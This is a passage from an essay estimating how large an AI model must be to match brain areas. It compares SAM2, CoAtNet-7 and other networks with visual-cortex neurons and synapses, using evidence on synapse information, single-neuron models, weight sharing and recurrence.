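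V1 may be nearer the low end of this range. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory used electron microscopy to compare V1 neurons from macaques and mice in layer 2/3, near the surface of the cortex. They found nearly 6,000 synapses on 107 macaque neurons and over 9,700 on 81 mouse neurons. According to UChicago Medicine's *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*, the macaque neurons received two to five times fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons. The counts average 56 and 120 per neuron, far too few for whole cells, so they are useful for comparing the species but not for estimating the total per cell.

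The team suspected that energy use explained why macaque neurons have fewer synapses than mouse neurons. They trained artificial recurrent networks under penalties for sending signals and for maintaining connections, and found that networks with more neurons ended up with sparser connections. An estimate of 10,000 synapses per neuron based on mouse data would fall to between 2,000 and 5,000 for a macaque. Applying the macaque range to V1 in one human hemisphere gives 1,250 to 3,100 synapses per SAM2 parameter. But the study covered only one cortical layer, and human V1 may not have exactly the macaque's ratio.

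Counting synapses instead of neurons greatly changes the ratio of parameters to biological units, but it does not necessarily change the estimate of model size. If we count synapses in both V1 and the target area, the formula becomes P × (T × s_T) ÷ (A × s_A), where s_T and s_A are the synapses per neuron in the target and in V1. If s_T and s_A are equal, they cancel, and the estimate for the prefrontal cortex stays at about 1 billion parameters when SAM2 is matched to V1 in both hemispheres. If prefrontal neurons have three times as many synapses as V1 neurons, the estimate triples. Neurons are unusually dense in V1, which leaves less room for synapses around each one, so counting synapses probably raises the estimate.

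The unit matters much more to estimators who skip the ratio and treat one synapse as one parameter. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a forum question about forecasting AI, applies this rule to the retina, which Moravec had used for his estimates. The retina has about 10 billion synapses, roughly the number of parameters in the largest networks at the time, and the post argues that Moravec's figures were therefore more than six orders of magnitude too low. That correction seems too large for the computation needed to run a network. Using 10 billion weights ten times a second takes 100 billion multiplications per second, which is only 100 times Moravec's figure of a billion operations per second. The post's better point is that Moravec compared the retina with hand-written edge-detection code, which may need far less computation than a network that has to learn the task.

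### What one synapse stores

Synapses and weights are interchangeable only if they store similar amounts of information. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015) measured how precisely a synapse can set its strength, using a three-dimensional electron microscope reconstruction of tissue from the rat hippocampus, a brain region needed for forming memories. A synapse there usually sits on a spine, a small bump on the receiving cell, and stronger synapses have larger spine heads.

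Bartol and colleagues looked for places where one axon, the fibre that carries a cell's output, made two or more synapses on the same stretch of the same receiving cell. These synapses had been exposed to the same signals, so any difference in size between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets synaptic strength. The spine heads in each pair were nearly the same size, although spine heads across the sample varied about sixtyfold. The researchers calculated that at least 26 sizes could be told apart over that range. A synapse that can take any of 26 distinguishable sizes can store log2(26), or about 4.7 bits.

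Some of the same researchers redid the calculation in 2024 using Shannon's information theory, and found 24 distinguishable sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse. Both studies use synapse size as a stand-in for strength, and both measured synapses in the rat hippocampus, not human V1. Synapses also transmit unreliably, so the receiving cell does not get 4.7 bits from a single spike. Bartol and colleagues estimated that the precision they measured requires averaging a synapse's activity over several minutes.

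Developers commonly store network weights as 16-bit numbers, but can often compress a trained model to 8 or even 4 bits per weight without losing much performance. At 4.7 bits per synapse and 1,000 synapses per neuron, one side of V1 stores about 180 times as many bits as SAM2 does at 16 bits per parameter, or 730 times as many if 4 bits are enough for SAM2. Counting bits instead of synapses and parameters therefore changes the ratio by at most a factor of about three. Using the compressed size also favors the network, because training usually needs higher precision and the brain never stops learning.

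The human cortex's 150 trillion synapses, at 4.7 bits each, would hold about 88 terabytes. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, more memory than he had. According to Carlsmith, Izhikevich instead regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Izhikevich's figure is over 100 times the cortex estimate because he assumed more synapses and allowed more memory for each.

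A synapse plausibly needs more than one number to describe it. Its effect changes over fractions of a second as it releases and replenishes transmitter. It may also hold chemical traces of recent activity that determine whether it will strengthen later. Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi showed in 2016 how a set of linked variables in each synapse, some fast and some slow, could protect old memories from new ones. In their model, the number of memories a network can hold grows almost in proportion to the number of synapses, whereas with simpler synapses it grows only as the square root of that number.

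During training, Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps two running averages for each weight, which developers discard when they release the model. An estimator should therefore compare a synapse with three numbers, the weight and its two averages, when estimating the capacity a brain needs for learning, and with the weight alone when estimating what it needs to perform a task it has already learned. The published estimates count only released weights.

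A synapse can also store information in its location, because the brain grows new synapses and removes old ones, changing which cells are connected as well as how strongly. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* puts an upper limit on each kind of storage by taking the logarithm of the number of options. A synapse with 26 possible strengths can store 4.7 bits in its strength, and one that could connect to any of 10,000 neighbouring cells can store another 13 bits in its location. An outside observer can read these values directly, but the brain has to recover them through spikes. The paper therefore also examines how much a working network can store and safely retrieve, which is the more relevant quantity and will usually be smaller.

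Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, estimated how much storage a complete map of human synapses would need. His simplest description of a synapse identifies the two neurons and the two terminals that meet there, and fuller ones add the position and radius of each terminal. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so identifying the two neurons alone takes 74. Adding these bits to the brain's side of a comparison with SAM2 would be a mistake, because a network does not store the identity of the units that a weight connects. The weight's position in its table already shows which they are.

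An axon often makes several synapses on the same receiving cell, which also complicates the comparison between synapses and weights. A weight connects one pair of units, so it corresponds more closely to all of these synapses together than to any one of them. Counting them together would reduce the brain's parameter count by a factor of a few. But Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, argues that the extra contacts are useful. Signals take different times to reach the cell body from different places on the cell, and in his simplified model several contacts at different distances help a neuron recognise patterns in the timing of its inputs. If he is right, each contact is a separate weight with its own delay.

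A sceptical commenter in the forum thread argued that a detail of a synapse does not matter unless it affects when the next cell fires, and that one bit of resolution might be enough. This argument applies much better to running a fixed brain than to learning, because slow variables that determine how a synapse will change tomorrow do affect later spikes.

### What one neuron computes

A unit in an ordinary artificial network adds its weighted inputs and applies a simple rule, such as outputting the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A cortical neuron receives inputs along dendrites, long branching fibres on which nearby synapses can strengthen one another's effects. If a neuron computes much more than a unit does, counting one weight per synapse leaves out some of that computation.

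In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained networks to imitate a single biological neuron to measure how much more complex it is than an artificial one. The networks imitated a detailed computer simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large output neuron, from the part of the rat cortex that handles touch. The simulation represents the shape of the dendrites and the electrical currents through the cell's membrane. The researchers fed it random spikes through 1,278 input channels and recorded the voltage at the cell body and the spikes the cell produced. The published version used more than 200 hours of simulated time.

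They then trained artificial networks on the same inputs to predict, for each millisecond, whether the cell would spike. Plain fully connected networks failed. The first to succeed was a temporal convolutional network, which slides the same filters along the recent history of the inputs. It had seven layers of 128 channels and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.9911. This is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network also explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage.

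An AUC of 0.99 can overstate a network's accuracy because most milliseconds contain no spike. False alarms in only 0.2% of milliseconds would add two false spikes every second. The fit is still impressive, and it held up when the researchers gave the cell clustered or synchronised inputs unlike those used in training.

In the later version, which Beniaguev reprints in his thesis, the researchers trained 137 networks of different sizes, and only those with five to eight layers reached the AUC of 0.9910 they had set as good enough. The complexity came mainly from NMDA receptors, molecules at excitatory synapses that pass more current when the surrounding membrane is already active. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did as well. To check that the method could detect a simple neuron, they applied it to a textbook model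 that sums its inputs, lets the total leak away and fires at a threshold. A single hidden unit matched that model with an AUC of 0.997.

They also simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses. A network with four hidden units could imitate the branch, and one of those units responded most when the synapses fired in order from the far end of the branch towards the cell body. An ordinary unit cannot distinguish this order from the reverse.

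Carlsmith included the 2020 result in a table comparing neuron models. For several models, the table gives the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires and the total for 100 billion neurons.

| Model of a neuron | FLOPs per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit, updated every 10 ms | 0.1 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's two-equation spiking model | 13 | 10^15 |
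| Hodgkin–Huxley model of membrane currents, cell treated as one compartment | 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted by Beniaguev and colleagues | 10,000,000 | 10^21 |

The fitted deep network in the last row has about 10 million parameters and uses each one about once every millisecond. That is 10^10 operations per second for one neuron, or 10^21 for 100 billion neurons. The rows do not cover quite the same work, because the deep network processes each synapse's input itself, while the simpler models need additional computation to deliver the inputs. Even so, the choice of neuron model alone changes the total by a factor of 100 million. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be required.

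Beniaguev warned that the fitted network was only an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, since training might have missed a smaller one that worked. The bound turned out to be very loose. Beniaguev had thought it might be fairly tight because the method had found a tiny network for the textbook neuron, but a method that finds small networks for simple neurons may still miss them for complicated ones.

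Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulated cell with far fewer parameters. Their ELM model keeps about 20 internal values that decay at different rates, and a small network updates them from the current inputs. These values act as a running memory, so the model does not have to reprocess the last 153 milliseconds of input at each step. It reached an AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 parameters, whereas the earlier type of network needed about 10 million. A version that first sums neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic branch might, needed about 8,000.

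If each parameter requires one operation per millisecond, as in Carlsmith's figure, the two versions of ELM would need 5 × 10^18 and 8 × 10^17 FLOP/s for a whole brain. The lower figure is less than ten times the top of the range that Carlsmith found plausible. Both versions modelled the same neuron as the earlier network, so the estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s mostly reflected how badly suited that network was. Estimates of the brain's computing power that still use 10^21 should be reduced by a factor of at least 200, which would bring them down to the higher ELM figure.

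Human neurons might push the estimated number of parameters per neuron back up. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares representative layer 2/3 neurons from humans and rats. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neuron's spikes less accurately than the rat neuron's at every depth tried. This is partly because human neurons have longer dendrites. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports an average total dendritic length of 11.6 millimetres in human layer 2/3 pyramidal neurons and 5.5 in rodent ones. Human cells are therefore harder to imitate, but the lower accuracy at a fixed network size does not directly give the number of extra parameters needed.

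The complexity of a neuron affects estimates of FLOP/s much more than estimates of parameters. Of the smaller ELM's 8,000 parameters, 1,278 are learned weights for individual inputs, and the other 6,700 or so describe how this kind of cell combines its inputs. If all cells of the same type work in the same way, a computer needs to store these 6,700 parameters only once per type. With a few hundred types of neuron, the shared parameters add up to a few million for the whole brain. The computer would still have to run the operations separately for every neuron.

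Beniaguev's thesis supports this division. It suggests that most learning in a neuron changes only the input layer of the equivalent network and leaves the deeper layers fixed. It also notes exceptions, because individual dendritic branches can change how strongly they respond. If every neuron adjusted all 6,700 of the other parameters for itself, the cortex's 16 billion neurons would need about 100 trillion more parameters. That is nearly as many as Pakkenberg's count of synapses, so the total would still less than double.

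*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks from complicated neurons, called ELM neurons, and varies the number of memory units inside each neuron separately from the number of neurons. It keeps the number of synapses per neuron fixed, so two of its networks can have the same neuron and synapse counts but differ in capacity.

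### Small networks that predict visual neurons

Other researchers have found that small networks can predict how visual neurons respond to pictures. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking* describes how Benjamin Cowley and colleagues recorded from V4 while macaques viewed carefully chosen natural images. They trained large networks that predicted the responses more than 30% better than competing models, then compressed these networks to about a thousandth of their size. Their 2023 preprint gave the reduction in parameters as 5,000-fold. The final models, published in *Nature* in February 2026, are small enough to send by email.

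All the compact models first broke the image into edges, colours and other simple features, then combined these in different ways. One group of V4 neurons responded to dots, and the researchers could trace how a compact model of such a neuron detected them. A large network may have room for many redundant features, so the successful compression shows that its original size was a poor guide to the complexity of the responses.

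In an earlier study, *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017) predicted the responses of 355 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques to 270 natural images. Their network had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 300 units, and it predicted about 40 neurons at a time. These sizes imply roughly 125,000 to 800,000 parameters, depending on how the network handles the edges of the image, or 3,000 to 20,000 per neuron. This is similar to the smaller versions of ELM.

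The predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the measured firing rates. The neurons' responses to the same image varied from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model could have reached only about 0.85. The network was within 10% of the limit for 54 of the 355 neurons, but it explained only 36% of the variation in average responses across all of them. Kindel and colleagues noted that 270 images are too few to train a deeper network well, so their network may be small partly because they had too little data. This is less of a concern for Cowley's models, because he trained large networks first and then found that he could shrink them.

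The amount of an image network needed to model neurons also depends on the brain area. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* models macaque V1 neurons with just the first layer of ConvNeXt, an image-recognition network, plus a separate output stage for each neuron. For 443 of 453 neurons, predictions correlated above 0.4 with average responses to new images. For V4, the researchers used the third layer of another network, ResNet50, and only 205 of 394 neurons passed the same test. These results are further evidence that a full object-recognition network like CoAtNet-7 is too large a match for V1.

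These small models are compatible with Beniaguev and colleagues' finding that modeling one cell took a deep network, because the two kinds of model predict different things. The deep network receives spikes on more than a thousand inputs and predicts the cell's output to the millisecond, for almost any pattern of input. Cowley's and Kindel's models receive a picture and predict how strongly a neuron will respond to it. Kindel and colleagues, for example, counted spikes over 50 milliseconds and averaged the counts over 20 showings of each image, which removes most of the timing that the deep network must reproduce.

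Natural images also produce only a small fraction of the input patterns that a neuron could receive. A complicated device can behave simply over a limited range of inputs, and a small network can imitate it there even if it fails elsewhere. The image models also replace everything between the eye and the recorded neuron, including thousands of cells in the retina and V1. They need few parameters to do this because they reproduce the overall result without representing the individual cells.

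For an estimate based on the functional method, the image models are the better guide to what the task requires, but they cover only responses to still images. The single-neuron networks cover any input the cell might get, but they also reproduce details that may not matter to the animal. Neither kind of model shows how many parameters a whole brain area needs, because that depends on how much of the work neurons can share, which a network that copies one neuron at a time cannot measure.

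## How brains and transformers reuse connections over space and time

Most vision networks apply the same weights at every position in an image. The cortex cannot, because each synapse connects two particular cells, so it needs a separate filter for each part of the visual field. This makes the cortex look large beside a network that does the same job. But the cortex also sends signals through loops, so it can use the same synapses several times on one image, while most image classifiers use each layer once. A network without loops may need extra layers to do the same work, which makes the cortex look smaller in comparison.

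### Weight sharing, layer by layer

Weight sharing means using one stored set of weights at many positions. Convolutional networks do this by sliding small filters across an image. A layer with 64 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels and reading 64 channels from the layer below, stores 3 × 3 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it applies them at 50,176 positions. With separate weights at each position, the layer would need about 1.85 billion.

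A transformer shares weights between tokens. A vision transformer of a common size cuts the same image into 196 patches and describes each patch with a list of 768 numbers. Each layer then does the following:

1. It multiplies each patch's list by three tables of weights, each 768 by 768, to produce a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which patches are relevant to one another, and the value is the information a patch passes on. All 196 patches use the same three tables.
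2. It compares each patch's query with the key of every patch and converts the results into attention weights, which set how much each patch takes from every other. There are 196 × 196 = 38,416 pairs. The layer computes the attention weights afresh for each image, so they are not parameters.
3. For each patch, it adds up the values of all patches in proportion to the attention weights and multiplies the sum by a fourth table of 768 by 768. All patches use this table too.
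4. It passes each patch separately through a small network that expands the list to 3,072 numbers and shrinks it back to 768. The two tables of weights for this step are again the same for every patch.

Real transformers split steps 2 and 3 between several parallel "heads", which does not change the number of parameters. The four square tables contain 2.4 million weights and the two tables in the last step contain 4.7 million, so the layer has P = 7.1 million parameters, apart from a few small terms, regardless of the number of patches. If each of the N = 196 patches had its own copy of every table, the layer would need N × P = 1.4 billion parameters. A network of twelve such layers would grow from 85 million parameters to 17 billion.

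Sharing weights reduces storage but not arithmetic, because the layer still multiplies by its weights 1.4 billion times for each image. A network that processes its input in a single pass does as many of these multiplications as it would need parameters without sharing. Its FLOPs therefore give a rough estimate of how many parameters it would have if, like the cortex, it had to store every copy.

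CoAtNet-7, the classifier that Zarncke paired with V1, has 2.5 billion parameters and needs 2.6 trillion FLOPs per image. If each use of a weight takes two FLOPs, a multiplication and an addition, the network uses each weight about 500 times and would need about 1.3 trillion parameters without sharing. Papers on vision networks often count the two operations as one FLOP, which would double both figures. V1 has 280 million neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 280 billion to 2.8 trillion synapses in total, so CoAtNet-7 without weight sharing would be about the same size as V1.

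That agreement depends on choosing a very large network. EfficientNet-B2, which Carlsmith used, needs a billion FLOPs per image, so it would have at most a billion parameters without weight sharing. V1 has at least 280 times that many synapses.

### How much copying inflates the visual cortex

Millidge suggested that vision models are so much smaller than the visual cortex partly because the brain makes many copies of the same filters. Much of the processing in the retina, in V1 and in the relay between them consists of simple filters, such as edge detectors, repeated for each patch of the image. By this argument, the visual cortex has far fewer "effective" parameters than synapses.

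Millidge doubted that this was the whole explanation, because recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion rely more on attention than on convolution, and the speech model Whisper uses convolution only at its start. Commenters on his post, *The Surprising Parameter Efficiency of Vision Models*, replied that vision transformers share weights too, by applying the same ones to every patch. One commenter attributed the brain's disadvantage to slow neurons. A graphics chip can run one small network over a stream of patches and still finish quickly, but the brain has to process the whole image at once to respond in time, which takes separate circuits for each part of the image.

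Hearing gives a better reason for Millidge's doubt. Sound arrives one moment at a time, so the auditory cortex can reuse the same synapses for each moment, much as Whisper reuses its weights. It may need separate copies for different pitches, but it doesn't have thousands of positions to cover at once. If copying explained the whole gap between cortex and networks, the gap should almost disappear for hearing, but in the same post Millidge put it at about two orders of magnitude for both vision and hearing. His figures are too rough to rule out a modest effect of copying, but they suggest that it is not the main cause.

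Copying might still explain some of the spread in dnhkng's ratios, which are 6 parameters per neuron for Parakeet and A1 and 0.8 to 1.6 for SAM2 and V1. If many V1 neurons hold copies of the same filters, a network that stores each filter once should need fewer parameters per V1 neuron. But Kokoro also handles sound over time, and it has only 0.8 parameters per neuron. With three pairs that differ in task, quality and brain area, nobody can isolate the effect of copying.

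The copies in the cortex are also not exact. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced weight sharing in 1980 in the Neocognitron, an early network modelled on the visual system, and wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses organise themselves this way. The xcorr blog post *Is early vision like a convolutional neural net?* (2021) argues that weight sharing is only a crude approximation of early visual cortex. V1 neurons connect mostly to their neighbours, and if those connections are roughly random, neurons with similar preferences will appear in many parts of the visual field. The neuroscientist Blake Richards added that learning could make these neurons more alike if every part of the field received similar input.

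But different parts of the visual field receive different input. Sharpness falls off away from the centre of gaze, the eyes turn towards faces, and hands tend to appear in the lower half of the view. Filters that develop separately will therefore differ, and some of the differences are useful because they reflect what usually appears where. xcorr cites known examples, such as V1's preference for orientations that radiate from the centre of gaze. Dividing V1's synapses by the number of positions in the image would treat all these differences as waste and so underestimate V1's effective size.

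Copying should matter less further along the ventral stream. A commenter on Millidge's post argued that simple features such as edges are the same everywhere in an image, but more abstract features are less uniform, so sharing saves less at higher levels. Applying a ratio from V1, where sharing saves the most, to areas with less copying will therefore underestimate the model's size.

The brain gets some reuse of its connections by moving the eyes. The eyes usually stay on one point for about 200 milliseconds (Kar and DiCarlo, 2023, *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*).

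As the eyes move, the part of V1 that handles the centre of gaze can apply the same synapses to several parts of a scene every second. This makes V1 a little more like a network that processes patches in turn, though far slower.

### Passing signals through the same connections again

*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* reports that every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has one or several non-feedforward connections running parallel to it. Some of these are lateral connections between neurons in the same area, and others are feedback connections from later areas to earlier ones. Most synapses on V1 neurons come from other cortical neurons, and only a minority carry signals from the eye. Kate Storrs told Open Philanthropy that a model of V1 would plausibly need lateral connections, because much of a V1 neuron's activity depends on neighbours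 that respond to nearby parts of the scene.

A recurrent layer can do more computation without storing more weights by running for more steps. Suppose it has w feedforward weights, which bring in the image x, and u recurrent weights, which bring in the layer's own previous activity. At step t its activity is h(t) = f(Wx + Uh(t−1)), where W and U are the tables of feedforward and recurrent weights and f is a simple rule such as setting negative values to zero. The layer stores P = w + u parameters whether it runs for one step or twenty.

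A feedforward network can do the same calculation with one layer for each step. The first layer computes h(1) from the image, the second computes h(2) from the image and h(1), and so on for T layers. If the layers share their weights, the network still stores P parameters. Otherwise, every layer needs its own copy of W, and every layer after the first needs its own copy of U, for a total of T × w + (T − 1) × u parameters, a little less than T × P.

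Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built a recurrent network and an unrolled version of it. The recurrent network ran for eight steps and had 28.9 million parameters, 17.9 million more than the 11.0 million in the same network without lateral connections. The formula gives 8 × 11.0 + 7 × 17.9 = 213 million parameters for the unrolled version, and the unrolled network they trained had 212.7 million.

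T × P is an upper limit because a feedforward network does not have to imitate the recurrent one step by step. To test how much recurrence helps at a fixed size, Spoerer and colleagues also trained larger feedforward networks on ImageNet and measured how often each network's first guess was right.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward baseline | 11.0M | 58.4% |
| Feedforward, wider filters | 39.8M | 56.5% |
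| Feedforward, more filters per layer | 40.0M | 60.3% |
| Feedforward, more layers | 28.9M | 62.7% |
| Recurrent | 28.9M | 64.4% |

The recurrent network was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best feedforward network of the same size. The deeper feedforward network had 2.6 times as many parameters as the baseline and was 4.3 points more accurate. If accuracy kept rising at that rate, a feedforward network would need about 1.5 times as many parameters as the recurrent one to match it, far less than the sevenfold increase from unrolling. Two data points are too few to fit a reliable trend, but the accuracy gap is small enough that a factor near seven is unlikely. The unrolled network was more accurate than the recurrent one, so its extra parameters did help.

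Spoerer and colleagues also let the recurrent network stop as soon as it was confident enough, so it spent less time on easy pictures. On average, it needed about as many FLOPs as a feedforward network of the same accuracy. Like weight sharing, recurrence saved parameters but not arithmetic. An estimate in FLOP/s, like Zarncke's or Carlsmith's, therefore avoids most of the problem that both kinds of reuse create for an estimate in parameters.

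Nayebi, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *Goal-Driven Recurrent Neural Network Models of the Ventral Visual Stream*, found an even smaller benefit from ordinary recurrence. They added two standard recurrent circuits to a six-layer image classifier, and neither did substantially better than a control with the same number of parameters that ran for only a few steps. Making the feedforward network wider or deeper improved accuracy more, with fewer parameters. Recurrence helped only after they designed a circuit that first passes the input through unchanged and then controls how much of it to keep.

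The researchers then searched through thousands of variations on this circuit and fully trained a middling one. It was nearly as accurate as ResNet-34, a feedforward network with almost twice as many layers, and had about 75% as many parameters. ResNet-34 was therefore about 1.3 times as large, close to the rough 1.5 from Spoerer and colleagues' results. In practice, recurrence seems to reduce the number of parameters needed by far less than a factor of T, at least for naming objects in still pictures.

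Among the networks that classified well, those with fewer units, rather than fewer parameters, best matched recordings from monkeys. Nayebi and colleagues took this as a sign that the brain uses recurrence to limit the number of neurons it needs. If so, a network that matches V1's neurons or synapses one for one could still be the wrong size, because the brain needs fewer neurons when it runs its synapses for longer.

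### How many passes object recognition takes

Kar et al. (2019) looked for pictures that primates recognise easily and a feedforward network does not, and timed the brain's response to them. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Two macaques and 88 people saw pictures for 100 milliseconds each and chose which of two objects they had seen. The researchers gave the same choices to AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier with no loops. Monkeys and AlexNet did about equally well on 149 "control" pictures, but monkeys and people did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" pictures.

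The researchers recorded spikes at 424 sites in the monkeys' IT cortex. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the spikes, and noted when the classifiers first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds after a control picture appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge picture appeared.

The 30-millisecond delay did not come from the early stages of vision. IT and V4 began responding to both sets of pictures at almost the same time. When the researchers matched the two sets for contrast and other simple properties, a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the pictures, and in two monkeys that had never learned the task.

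AlexNet predicted 44% of the explainable variation in IT's responses 90 to 110 milliseconds after the picture appeared, but less than 20% later, when IT was solving many of the challenge pictures. Feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses better, and so did CORnet, a four-layer network with recurrent connections. This fits the unrolling argument, since extra layers can stand in for extra passes. In another experiment, the researchers followed each picture with a scrambled image, which other studies suggest cuts off recurrent processing. This hurt recognition of the challenge pictures more than of the control pictures when the pictures were shown for 167 milliseconds or less, but not when they were shown for 267 milliseconds.

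Kar et al. cite a proposal that each stage of the ventral stream takes 10 to 15 milliseconds. At that rate, an extra 30 milliseconds would allow only two or three more stages, and a 200-millisecond glance would allow 13 to 20. That total includes the first pass from the eye to IT, so T for rapid recognition is probably well below 20.

The case for recurrence is strong but indirect, because a delay could also come from a slower feedforward route. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) raised the possibility that recurrent connections, though abundant, play only a superficial part in the core computation. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that, in several kinds of study, one feedforward sweep was largely enough to recognise an object despite changes in its position, size and angle. It adds that partly hidden or crowded objects probably need more. Both views fit Kar et al.'s results, since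 only a fifth of their pictures were challenge pictures, which they chose because a feedforward network failed on them.

In their preprint *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026) question whether even the first sweep is a single pass. They recorded simultaneously from V1, V4 and IT in two macaques viewing 1,000 photographs from 100 categories. They tested when V4 activity helped to predict later IT activity, beyond what IT's own earlier activity predicted.

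V4's activity predicted IT's in two periods. In the first, V4's activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT's at 74, and in the second, V4's activity at about 80 milliseconds predicted IT's at about 120. Neuroscientists usually average over both periods when they measure the feedforward response. The patterns that V4 predicted in the first period resembled those in the early layers of an image classifier, and the patterns in the second resembled those in its later layers.

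This might mean that the same V4 synapses carry two different messages within 50 milliseconds, which would be the most efficient form of reuse over time. But the best weights for predicting IT from V4 also differed between the two periods, so the brain could instead be using two sets of connections once each. A statistical prediction cannot show which connections carried the signal.

The preprint also shows that averaging IT's activity over time loses information about the category. A simple classifier that read IT's average activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds named the right category 24.6% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing. A small recurrent network that read the activity in 20 successive steps reached 42.5%. The same network reached only 25.4% with the average, and 30% when the researchers shuffled the order of the steps in training, so most of the improvement came from how the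 activity changed over time. Treating IT as if it produced one fixed list of features, as a feedforward classifier does, therefore understates the information it provides to the rest of the brain.

In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) extended this line of work to people. They found that recurrence changes the geometry of visual representations, the pattern of similarities between the brain's responses to different images.

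### Attention and local wiring

Attention and cortical wiring differ most in how far a signal can travel in one step. In a transformer layer, each patch can draw on any other patch, however far apart they are. In the cortex, long horizontal connections take up space and use energy, and most connections are short. According to xcorr, this is partly why a V1 neuron responds to only a small part of the visual field, since its neighbours receive signals from almost the same place.

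In the 196-patch example, linking every pair of patches through fixed weights, with a 768-by-768 table for each pair, would take 22.7 billion parameters. Attention links all the pairs with only 2.4 million because it computes the strength of each link as needed. Fixed links from each patch to only itself and its eight nearest neighbours would take about a billion parameters, but a signal would then need up to 13 steps to cross the 14-by-14 grid.

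A recurrent layer with short connections can spread information across the image by running for longer, while a transformer does it in one layer with more arithmetic. The cortex can also use feedback from later areas, where neurons respond to larger parts of the scene. This feedback can reach V1 faster than a signal passing from neighbour to neighbour. The number of layers in a transformer doesn't correspond directly to a number of cortical steps, nor does the number of weights correspond directly to a number of synapses.

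### The networks in the published estimates

The published estimates do not use plain feedforward transformers to represent vision or hearing. CoAtNet-7, for example, uses convolutions in its early stages and attention in its later ones. It has no loops, so it uses its weights only once at each position. It shares weights most heavily in the early stages, which process the image at the finest resolution and are closest to V1 in function.

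Parakeet also combines the two. Each layer of its encoder, which turns sound into features, uses attention and a convolution over time. The 2025 version's decoder, which turns the features into text, contains a small recurrent network that keeps track of the words so far, but most of the model's 600 million parameters are in the encoder.

SAM2 processes each frame of a video with a transformer and stores a summary of it in memory. It then uses attention to combine the next frame with this memory. The loop runs from one frame to the next, not several times over one image, so SAM2 is closer to the cortex than CoAtNet-7 when it follows a moving object, but not when it outlines an object in a photograph.

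For these vision networks, weight sharing calls for a larger correction than recurrence does. Spoerer's and Nayebi's experiments suggest that adding loops might cut their parameters by about a third, while giving CoAtNet-7 a separate copy of every weight for every position would multiply its parameters by 500 or more. Comparing parameters with synapses in V1 is therefore much more likely to overestimate the size of the network needed to match V1 than to underestimate it.

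Stable Diffusion reuses its weights in another way, by applying them at each of many small steps. Millidge thought these steps might save parameters. A commenter objected that some single-step image generators perform about as well, and that diffusion models themselves can work with very few steps. If the commenter is right, repeated steps explain little of the gap.

Another commenter applied the idea to language models. GPT-3 has about 200 times as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, and the commenter suggested that it might use many of them for unrolled loops, with separate layers doing what one looped layer could do. This is the T × P argument again, but the commenter did not test it. GPT-3 also loops in a different way, because a language model runs all of its layers once for each token it writes. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore uses its weights at least 1,000 times. The 12-to-14-billion-parameter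 models that dnhkng wanted to explain can use these repeated passes to reason step by step, whereas CoAtNet-7 has to label a picture in one pass.

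## Sparse spikes and dense matrix arithmetic

The amount of computation a system does depends as much on how often it uses its connections as on how many it has. A synapse does most of its computing when a spike arrives, and most cortical neurons are silent most of the time. A typical artificial network multiplies by every weight for every input, even when the input carries little signal. V1 therefore probably performs fewer operations per second than CoAtNet-7, the classifier Zarncke paired with it, even though V1 has at least a hundred times as many connections.

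### How often cortical neurons fire

If N neurons have s synapses each and fire r times a second on average, their synapses receive N × s × r spikes a second in total. The firing rate r is hard to measure. Several early estimates of the brain's computing power put it at 10 or even 100 spikes a second, and Carlsmith thought 100 was too high. Recordings from living animals usually give between 0.01 and 10, and the neuroscientists he consulted tended to use 1 to 10.

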